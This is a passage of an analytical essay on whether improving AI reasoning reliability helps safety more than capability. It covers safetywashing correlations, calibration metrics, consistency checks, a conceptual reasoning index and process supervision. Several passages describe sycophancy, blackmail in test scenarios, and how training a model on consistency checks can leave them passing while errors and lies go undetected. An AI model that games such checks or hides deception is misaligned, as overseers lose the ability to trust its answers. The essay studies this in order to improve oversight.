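Developers could also improve the rate by restricting who may use a new model and for what. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which nobody may use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which The Straits Times reports it may lengthen. If safety researchers can use the model during the wait, better reasoning helps them before it helps to build the next model. This would partly answer the reader who asked how to stop people from using less sloppy models for both. But the rule would have little effect on D unless Anthropic's competitors also followed it, and somebody would have to decide which projects count as capabilities work. A verifier like DeepSeek's would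 be hard to classify, because it can check safety arguments and also train a model to be better at mathematics.

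## Do measures of reliable reasoning track anything beyond general capability?

The people who argued with Demski about rates had no measurements to settle the matter, but Ren and colleagues' paper on safetywashing offers a way to get some. They argue that if models rank in nearly the same order on a "safety" benchmark (a standard test with a score) as on tests of general ability, then the benchmark mostly measures general ability, and a company can score higher on it by training a bigger model. They suspect that parts of safety research rest on the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

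### How the test works

The method has three steps.

1. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and logic. This gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores are more spread out.
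2. They then looked for the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. If B is the rescaled table and v the list of weights, with length 1, the capability score of model *i* is (Bv)ᵢ.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores, with higher always meaning safer. This rank correlation is the **capabilities correlation**. Ren and colleagues give it in percent, and −100 percent means that one ranking reverses the other.

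If there were only two capability benchmarks and their scores rose together, each would have a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model one standard deviation above average on the first and one below average on the second would score 0. In the real data, the first component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance among the chat models. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

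*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), by adamk, Ren and colleagues, summarizes the paper on LessWrong. A reader asked why they hadn't just averaged the benchmarks. Co-author adamk replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that tell models apart better, but suspected that averages would lead to much the same conclusions.

Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for interpreting the results. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that try to measure similar skills, correlate at 81.5 percent. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5 percent on average. The researchers say a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near these levels isn't very distinct from capability, and they call anything below 40 percent low.

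### What tracked capability in 2024

About half of the safety benchmarks they examined had a high correlation with capability. These are the results that bear most on reasoning:

| Benchmark | What a model must do | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ANLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another, on examples that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
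| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests despite added text that a program has optimised to defeat refusals | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

ANLI scores track general capability about as closely as SAT scores track ACT scores. TruthfulQA follows the capability score more closely than MATH does (61.5 percent), even though MATH, a set of competition problems, is one of the 12 benchmarks that make up the score.

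These numbers are less surprising for reasoning than they would be for racial bias, because the capability score already includes several reasoning tests. One of them, LogiQA, tests logical reasoning and has an 86.1 percent correlation with the score it is part of. Almost any test of whether a model reasons validly should therefore correlate highly with the score. That supports the critic who said that removing slop amounts to adding capability, but it doesn't show whether this capability helps safety research more than it adds to the danger.

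GPQA and QuALITY are on the list because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI work that people can't fully judge unaided. These experiments can test whether some form of help gets a person closer to the truth. The correlation is based on how many questions a model answers correctly by itself, so it doesn't show whether a supervision method works. Ren and colleagues object that many of these methods end up as ways to raise scores on question answering and mathematics, and that existing evaluations can't separate better supervision from higher scores.

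By contrast, the more capable of these models were more sycophantic. They more often changed their answers to suit the user, which is a failure of reasoning robustness. Results for spotting errors were mixed. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content in a text, the correlation with capability was 89.1 percent for dialogues but only 18.4 percent for answers to questions. "Reasoning reliability" covers several skills, and they don't all improve together in this data.

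Twenty-six models is also a small sample. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40 percent across 26 independent models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to nearly 70 percent. These models weren't fully independent, since eight of them were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The correlations around 80 percent are reliable enough, but the difference between 30 and 50 percent is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

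### How the choice of metric decides the verdict

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, can look almost the same as general capability or almost unrelated to it, depending on the metric. A common metric is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower scores are better. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between better Brier scores and accuracy. For the same models, they also measured root-mean-square calibration error, which compares each level of confidence with the share of answers at that level that are right. Its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1 percent.

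The Brier score has two parts. Suppose a model gives one answer to each question with confidence c, and p is the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. Then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

The first part is the calibration error, and its square root is the other metric. The second part, called refinement, doesn't depend on whether the stated confidence is accurate. It gets very small when the model is almost always right. Here are two invented models:

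| Model | Right | Claims | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |
| Perfectly calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The overconfident model scores much better, although it is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies. It would still score better, at 0.10, if its stated confidence were 100% every time. A company could therefore train a more accurate model, leave it overconfident, and report the better score as an improvement in calibration.

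Ren and colleagues recommend the calibration error for this reason. But that metric has a flaw too, because it doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Two models could each be right 60 percent of the time on a four-option test. The first claims 60 percent confidence on every question, while the second claims 90 percent on half of them and 30 percent on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have a calibration error of 0, but only the second model's confidence helps a reviewer decide which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference, at 0.15 for the second model and 0.24 for the first. Even a model that guessed at random and always claimed 25 percent confidence would have a calibration error of 0. So the metric with the low correlation with general capability isn't always the more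 useful one.

The version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers has a similar problem. Among chat models, the score's correlation with capability is 32.8 percent when answers only have to be truthful, and 72.9 percent when they must also be informative, which "I have no comment" is not. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" will miss much of what Demski wants and will look more like a test of capability.

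The same thing happens with newer models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, resembles proof checking. A model reads 571 records of AI agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records labeled correctly, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores. The share of safe records labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16, but a model could get full marks on that measure by calling every record safe.

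R-Judge's official metric has the opposite flaw. A model that calls everything unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. The correlation between MMLU and the share of safe records passed was 0.85 in their first nine models but only 0.16 with 20 models.

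### Do the results hold for newer models?

The chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, which include Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen 1.5, all predate o1 and the other models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues expected some of their numbers to change. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA correlated less strongly with scale among earlier, weaker models, and they thought it reasonable to predict that sycophancy would follow the same path.

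In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied a broader set of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they dropped eight of the benchmarks from the main analysis. They tested whether benchmarks that share a label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", rank models more alike than benchmarks with different labels do, rather than computing a capability score. This was often not the case for reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics, agreed more with capability benchmarks than with each other.

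The team also tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions that assumed a single ability explains a model's results on both with predictions that assumed a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities raised the score by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. It raised the score by 0.062 for a test of refusing harmful requests paired with a test of not refusing harmless ones. The method can therefore detect a real difference between abilities, but it found hardly any between reasoning and knowledge.

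Desai and colleagues' findings held when they analysed the 27 models from before October 2024 separately from the 26 later ones, which is the best sign that the pattern seen in 2024 isn't only an artefact of old models. But on questions with a fixed answer, they told models to reply in a set form, such as only a number, which leaves little room for visible working. The way a benchmark is scored also predicted agreement better than its subject did, so two tests may agree partly because both are multiple choice. Finally, they didn't correct for general ability, so two different skills can look like one if bigger models are better at everything.

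Safety benchmarks measure more than one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight of them across 134 models. One underlying factor explained 47 percent of the variance, and it took three to explain 77 percent and fit the data well. So a general claim that "safety" does or doesn't track capability is probably wrong for some benchmarks.

### Correlations across models and the effect of research

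Even if proof checking has a high capabilities correlation, the researcher who trains a model to find circular steps isn't necessarily doing capabilities work. Spelling and arithmetic scores rise together among schoolchildren of different ages, but a spelling course doesn't teach arithmetic. Similarly, the correlation describes which abilities tend to occur together in finished models, while her project changes a single model and could improve its proof checking much more than its general capability.

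A correlation between reliable reasoning and capability across models can miss the effects of training. In Kong and colleagues' study, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more of the invalid ones, yet training turned a mediocre prover into a good checker. In Ren and colleagues' data, calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in the base models they come from, so something in the way companies turn base models into chat models made calibration worse. The correlation between calibration error and accuracy barely changed.

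This matters because Ren and colleagues judge safety work by what a technique does to a model. To apply that standard to the verifier, someone would have to train a model with the method, compare it with a copy that didn't get this training, and see how much each skill improved. Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant like this, and say the Brier score may be fine for comparing techniques on a single model. But they don't trust researchers to keep doing it. In early work on making image classifiers robust, researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, and later work drifted away from them.

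Their worry is reasonable, especially as they think some researchers present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. If training a bigger model raises the score on a popular benchmark, many people will do that. But this is an argument about which scores the field should compete on. A researcher who ran and published the controlled comparison would have better evidence about her method than any correlation across models.

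A commenter on the LessWrong post, shash42, argued that a safety score could also rise with capability because of safety work, since later models are usually more capable and their developers have presumably put more safety research into them. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on tests that reward ignorance of how to make weapons, with correlations between −81 and −88 percent. The commenter gave this as an example of a correlation that could turn positive without any change to the tests, if companies start to remove this knowledge from their best models. Somebody could also get a low correlation on purpose by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

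The co-author adamk agreed that readers shouldn't infer causation from these numbers, which depend on the models and on the capability benchmarks used in the score. The authors don't claim that a correlation will persist in more capable models. adamk called correlations "a practical starting point" and thought the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways, or even from the same family.

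In a larger set of about 40 models, Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer. Within developers, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks averaged 0.26, while the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios averaged −0.14. Both correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, and models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had made them. Each developer contributed only a few models, and the capability score covered only knowledge and science questions, but the results are roughly what one would expect if training choices affect safety apart from capability. However, they concern how models behave, not how well they reason.

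### "Scaling will solve it anyway"

Ren and colleagues also use the correlations to argue that if a property improves as models get bigger, capabilities researchers will deliver it, so safety researchers should move to problems that will remain. adamk and colleagues write that highly correlated safety issues "will shrink in importance as capabilities inevitably improve". They add that safety researchers may have little computing power once AI automates AI research, and shouldn't use it on something close to maximising intelligence.

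"Safetywashing" gives advice about where an extra researcher makes a difference. It doesn't claim that more capable AI is safer overall, and the models that did better on TruthfulQA also tended to have more knowledge of weapons. The advice fits what happened in mathematics, where DeepSeek built a self-checking prover without any safety motive.

However, a rank correlation doesn't measure how much a score rises. Two safety benchmarks could both correlate perfectly with capability, even if scores from the weakest model to the strongest rise from 20 to 90 on the first and only from 20 to 25 on the second. Scaling may soon solve the first problem but is nowhere near solving the second. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked about the paper's brief mention of "slope" and suggested that slope alone might capture what matters for safetywashing, namely whether a score rises a lot when capability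 does. adamk answered that the authors hadn't thought closely about whether slope or correlation was better and had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure.

The advice also ignores timing. Scaling may well make reasoning reliable, but Wentworth's imaginary safety team needs reliable reasoning by the time it asks an AI how to align superintelligence. A property can improve with every new model and still fall further behind what people need from it. In the earlier example with 100 hard questions, the stronger model was more accurate, yet a larger share of the answers that reviewers accepted from it were wrong.

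How far reliable reasoning lags behind general capability probably depends on the subject. The 12 capability benchmarks all have known answers, as do TruthfulQA, GPQA, QuALITY and ANLI, so we can't use them to measure directly whether models are getting better at conceptual reasoning, which has no answer key. If Greenblatt is right that slop will persist on the work that is hardest to check, it makes sense to leave reliability to capabilities researchers for mathematical proofs, but not for arguments about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

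Ren and colleagues' advice also makes a high correlation harder to interpret. They want researchers to find training techniques that tie safety properties to capability, so that each bigger model is also safer. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later post, similarly argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as computing power grows. One of its examples is a debate between AI assistants that makes people more confident in the models' honesty the longer it runs. If someone found a technique that made models better at admitting holes in their arguments as they grew, and every company adopted it, that skill would soon have a high capabilities correlation. Anyone who saw only the later correlation might conclude that the skill had never needed safety researchers.

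## Is logical consistency a safety property or a sign of general skill?

Nobody has an answer key for a plan to align superintelligence. Logical consistency attracts safety researchers because they can test for it without one.

Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is that a certain AI company will pause training next year, and the model answers 0.3. In a separate conversation, she asks how likely it is that the company will pause *and* that its main rival will follow, and the model answers 0.4. Whenever both things happen, the first one happens too, so the second number can't be higher than the first. She can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about either company, but she can't tell which.

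A bettor could make money from this mistake. If the model traded at its own prices, she could buy a ticket from it for 30 cents that pays a dollar if A happens, and sell it a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if both A and B happen. She would start 10 cents ahead, and if she had to pay out on the ticket she sold, the one she bought would pay her the same amount.

Suppose a model gives a safety plan a 0.98 chance of working, a 0.02 chance of failing, and a 0.95 chance of both working and persuading the company's board. These answers are consistent, but if the plan is hopeless, the model is confidently wrong, and comparing its answers with one another won't reveal this. Consistency checks can prove that a model has made an error, but passing them is much weaker evidence that its answers are true.

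### What the checks found

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned the idea into a general method. They looked for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. Anyone who understands the relation can then catch a mistake, even in a system far better than they are at the task.

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs already play well above human level. One such program, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. They tested this on 200,000 boards. The rating moved by more than 0.05 on 20.2 percent of them and by more than 0.5 on 0.09 percent, or about 180 boards. In one position from a master game, Leela gave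 Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, but lowered the chance to 0 after Black played it.

When the chess engine Leela searched eight times as many positions before answering, it played better and its consistency failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer. But Leela can still make mistakes that a beginner would recognise, even though it beats every human. An algorithm that looked for positions likely to cause trouble found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

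Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI models to forecast future events. The table shows how often each model broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only move one way, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
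| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The team repeated identical questions and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the bad violations of the rewording rule. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on simple consistency rules, which suggests that consistency comes with general skill. But it barely improved on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues thought harder checks might keep exposing errors in much stronger models.

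### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether inconsistent models also make worse forecasts. They wrote ten rules and applied them to questions about events from mid-2024, which were too recent to be in the models' training data but whose outcomes the team already knew. Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model. If the model gives a probability p that something will happen and q that it won't, then

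inconsistency = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is 0 when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which the team used as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give about 0.057 because the measure penalizes errors near certainty more. The same betting method gives about 0.011 for the conjunction example, 0.3 against 0.4, so the model would narrowly fail.

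OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the first rule (that p and q add up to 1) on 58 percent of the pairs made from prediction-market questions. The more consistent models tested also tended to forecast more accurately. Overall inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The models' error rates on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at only 0.38 and 0.55.

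Consistency seems to have predicted forecasting skill better than general knowledge did. But Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, and they say part of the correlation may arise because better models are better at both.

Some rules were also much better indicators of forecasting error than others. Under one rule, the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the market questions. For the rule that two probabilities must add up to 1, the correlation was −0.36 on questions made from news articles, so models that broke it more often were, if anything, slightly better forecasters on those questions.

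A forecaster that knows nothing can still pass some of the checks, which makes those checks poor tests of knowledge and helps explain the difference. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50 percent to every question passes three of their checks. Under their rules, it also passes four more, including the conjunction check. It fails only three of the ten, and two of those, both about conditional probabilities, were among the best predictors of accuracy.

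### Consistency in 2026

Newer models still contradict themselves. *PotARCin* (2026) compares models' answers to visual puzzles with programs the same models wrote to express each puzzle's rule. On an established set of puzzles, GPT-5.4's answers matched its own program 94 percent of the time when it only had to classify finished grids, and 77 percent of the time when it had to produce an exact grid. On another set, P-ARC, the figures were 68 and 38 percent. An answer that doesn't match the program may still be correct if the program's rule is wrong.

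*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related measure of how often a model's use of a concept in its own writing agrees with how it later judges that use. Demski complains about a similar inconsistency, in which a model can explain circular arguments and then writes one.

There is also some evidence that consistency depends on more than calculating well. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares older and newer models from seven families as they choose between gambles. The newer models chose more consistently, and in six families they also stayed closer to the option with the higher expected value (average payoff). Miscalculation explained at most 5 percent of any model's departures from that option, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11 percent. The study concludes that the gain in consistency didn't come from learning to compute expected value. In six families,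 the newer model was also less likely to cite the story around the gamble when explaining its choice. That looks more like a change in which information models use than an improvement in arithmetic, though using the right information is arguably a general skill too.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Puzzles and gambles are very different from the questions that Wentworth's safety team would ask. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index intended to be closer to those questions. The team, based at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built the index with Anthropic. It combines three benchmarks.

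| Benchmark | What a model must do | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a position as an expert would | 560 positions, 1,461 arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that fit together | About 14,000 constraints of 18 types; only the 567 that people approved count | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

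A model that reached all three ceilings would score 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model so far, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, give or take 2.1.

Only ACCoRD measures logical consistency. It includes checks like the one in the conjunction example, and puts the questions to separate copies of the model so that none can see the others' answers. A perfectly consistent model would get full marks on ACCoRD even if its beliefs were false, but this would be worth only 20 points on the index.

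LMCA matters most here. It relies on the idea that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a position that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The position is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

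The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so one critique is wrong to claim that it already contains an "ought". Three experts gave that critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it as insightful. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, because anyone who calls all her beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. The experts scored a critique that made this point between 0.95 and 1. A model that can't tell these two critiques apart would also struggle to notice when a safety argument assumes its conclusion.

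According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The ceiling is below 100 because the experts don't fully agree.

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score largely means agreeing with her. To see how much this matters, the team had four to six people rate about 50 critiques independently and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. In the 2025 paper, the team concludes that rating arguments instead of conclusions makes judgements much less subjective but not fully objective, and that other raters might have produced different results. They also warn that models wrote many of the weak critiques while the team wrote many of the strong ones, so a model could score well partly by recognising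 the style.

DTBench tests reasoning about situations in which someone has predicted an agent's choice, or in which copies of the agent face the same decision. The team behind it thinks such reasoning could help AI systems avoid disastrous failures to cooperate. Random guessing gets 40 percent of the scored questions right, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 already gets 98 percent. Another 130 questions ask which decision theory a model favours, but they aren't scored because they have no agreed answers.

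### Would better scores help safety more than danger?

Cooper and colleagues expect that AI will eventually do most of the work that reduces AI risk, so they think a lot depends on when it can do this work compared with when it gains dangerous capabilities. In the calculation about dual-use skills, they want to bring the first date (S) forward by more than the second (D).

MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a project page for prospective MATS research fellows, acknowledges that many of the relevant skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, also cause AI risk, and that companies will improve them anyway. The team wants to find skills that would make the future better but that ordinary training will neglect or even damage, for example by making models sycophantic.

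The best evidence of neglect comes from the 2025 paper. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models on an earlier version of LMCA, one with and one without the long "thinking" that companies train mainly on mathematics and code. Thinking helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one, and most of the differences were small. The researchers' best guess was that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to conceptual ones.

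More recent results are less clear. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, other researchers working with LMCA had Claude Opus 4.8 rate critiques with and without written reasoning, and found that reasoning cut its ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050. This comparison differs from the one in the 2025 study, where the models wrote out an analysis even when they didn't "think" first. But it suggests that reasoning can now help a strong model with these questions.

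The index has risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing. That trend is based on each company's most generally capable model at the time of its release. So conceptual reasoning has improved along with general capability, even though few developers can have been aiming at the index, since most of these models came out before it existed. According to the 2025 paper, LMCA scores also "align well" with general capabilities. GPT-5 scored highest, and a company's newer or larger models usually did better than its older or smaller ones.

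This makes a high capabilities correlation likely. The paper bases its conclusion on comparing its ranking with other leaderboards, and the announcement of the index gives no correlation. The team publishes the scores at conceptualreasoning.ai, so anyone could calculate their correlation with a general capabilities measure.

The correlation between the index and general capability probably wouldn't be perfect. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other tests but not on this one. Fable 5's score even includes answers from Opus 5 where Fable 5 refused to respond. These exceptions show that the index isn't identical to general capability, but a few reversals between strong models from the same company could easily occur even with a correlation of 80 or 90 percent.

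The team expects LMCA to start saturating in about a year. If that is right, ordinary progress will soon produce models that judge these arguments nearly as well as experts do, and the project can speed this up by a year at most. Any larger contribution from the project would have to come from harder work that LMCA doesn't yet measure. LMCA scores how well a model judges other people's arguments, and a model that does this perfectly might still be unable to produce a good alignment plan.

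*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred of the expert-rated critiques. On critiques it hadn't seen, the trained model closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. In one test, the original model scored 29 percent of the worst model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model scored none that high. The gain remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised their wording.

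Such a large effect from so little data fits the claim that ordinary training neglects this skill. But the post reports no results for mathematics, coding or deception. Without those, nobody can tell whether the training meets Ren and colleagues' standard, which requires it to improve conceptual judgement disproportionately.

### The missing argument

The team has not yet published its full case. In a version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, Cooper writes that posts "properly arguing the case" for this kind of work will follow. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also promises a later explanation of why the research helps safety more than capabilities.

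WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* had complained about this gap before the index came out. The blogger wants AI to reason better and strongly suspects that some way of doing this would be very good for humanity. The blogger could see that Oesterheld's team had a safety case in mind, but found no explanation of why the work would improve safety more than it would increase danger.

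The post proposes that researchers define the qualities of reasoning they think are especially valuable, then measure them against harmful ones such as strategic deception. For instance, they could test how much improving a model's probabilistic consistency also increases its ability or tendency to deceive. The eventual aim is a benchmark on which developers can score higher only by improving the qualities that favour safe AI.

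To do this well, researchers would need the same controlled comparison as for the proof verifier, with separate tests for a model's ability to deceive and its tendency to do so, because a model could get better at keeping a false story consistent when told to without becoming more likely to lie by choice.

Training a model to be more consistent could make its lies harder to catch. Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might help to catch models that lie, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. An interrogator relies on the same assumption when she questions two suspects separately. But training that makes a model's answers more consistent across separate conversations could also make its lies more consistent.

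However, the proposal would leave out part of the critics' case, because a model that never deceives anyone can still speed up AI research. A fuller comparison would also measure how much the training improves a model's ability to build its successor.

### A test or a training target

People can use consistency checks to find errors in a model's answers, or they can train the model to pass the checks. Using the checks only to find errors adds little to what the model can do. Training is more likely to change the model's abilities, and it can also make the checks less reliable as a warning of errors.

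Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A set of consistency checks flags 30 of the wrong answers, along with 10 right ones, because a right answer can clash with a wrong one. The company then trains the model on those checks until it rarely fails them, but the model learns nothing new about the subject.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 40 |
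| Wrong answers flagged | 30 | 3 |
| Right answers flagged | 10 | 1 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 17% | 39% |

The model looks far more reliable after training, yet anyone who trusts its unflagged answers is now wrong more than twice as often.

Two experiments suggest that this could happen. Fluri and colleagues used prompts as a rough stand-in for training. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, bad violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent. But violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, and performance on Bayes' rule didn't improve.

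Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for a reworded version, the forecaster answers about 0.55. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably on other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate. The researchers warned that a model trained on consistency scores might learn to raise the scores without becoming a better forecaster. They also said anyone who wants to train models this way should first weigh the benefits and harms for safety.

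Neither experiment changed the model, and both used models that are now old. Training the model might work better. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a model to satisfy many different rules at once without a consistent picture of the world. They suggest training on a random selection of rules or having a second model invent checks that the first is likely to fail.

But successfully training models to be consistent would again raise the question of whether the work improves safety or general capability. If training on some rules leaves a model just as inconsistent on others, it does little for safety, although inconsistency on the other rules can still serve as a warning. If the training makes the model consistent everywhere because the model now understands the world better, it has probably also made the model more capable in general. Such training could still be worthwhile,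 but people would have to defend it by its effect on total risk, not by claiming that consistency is a separate safety property.

Researchers can preserve some of the warning by keeping part of their tests out of training. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* offered an early release of the LMCA data only to people who had a safety-related use for it and whom the team knew or could easily vet. Restricting access also makes it a little harder for others to use the data purely for capabilities work. ACCoRD is harder to protect because, even if its 567 approved constraints stay secret, a developer can write thousands more of the same 18 types. A model trained on those could score highly on the secret ones without its answers being any closer to the truth.

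## Does training models to find and correct errors help people supervise them?

Consistency checks can show that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, but not which one or where its reasoning failed. A supervisor usually needs to know both. OpenAI published two early attempts to train models to locate errors, one in 2023 and one in 2024, and its researchers argued both times that the work would help with safety.

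### Grading every step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared two ways to train a reward model, which is a model that scores other models' output. With outcome supervision, the reward model learns from whether each solution reached the right final answer. With process supervision, it learns from feedback on each step. The second method worked like this:

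1. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark, one step per line.
2. People marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first mistake. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.
3. The team trained the reward model to predict these labels. Its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which it gets by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps.
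4. GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

Suppose a solution has four steps and the reward model gives each a 95 percent chance of being right. The solution's score is the product of those chances, 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A solution with three steps at 99 percent and one at 30 percent scores only about 0.29, so a single circular step can give an otherwise good proof a low score.

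The step labellers mostly saw solutions that the latest reward model rated highly despite their wrong final answers. These are close to what Demski calls slop. In a smaller simulation, the team estimated that labelling such solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

With process supervision, the reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out MATH problems. The team also tested 234 questions from recent school and competition exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training. Process supervision got 72.9 percent of them right, compared with 63.8 percent for outcome supervision and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the supervision method. But process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment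 that used the same solutions for both methods, with the large reward model providing the labels instead of people.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer as well as more accurate. It rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse, so people should find the reasoning easier to follow. A model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to reach them in ways nobody wanted. Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, which is known as an alignment tax, and a company in a hurry to release the strongest model may not want to use them. With process supervision the tax was negative, because the method also led to more correct answers. The team hoped this result would encourage other developers to adopt the method.

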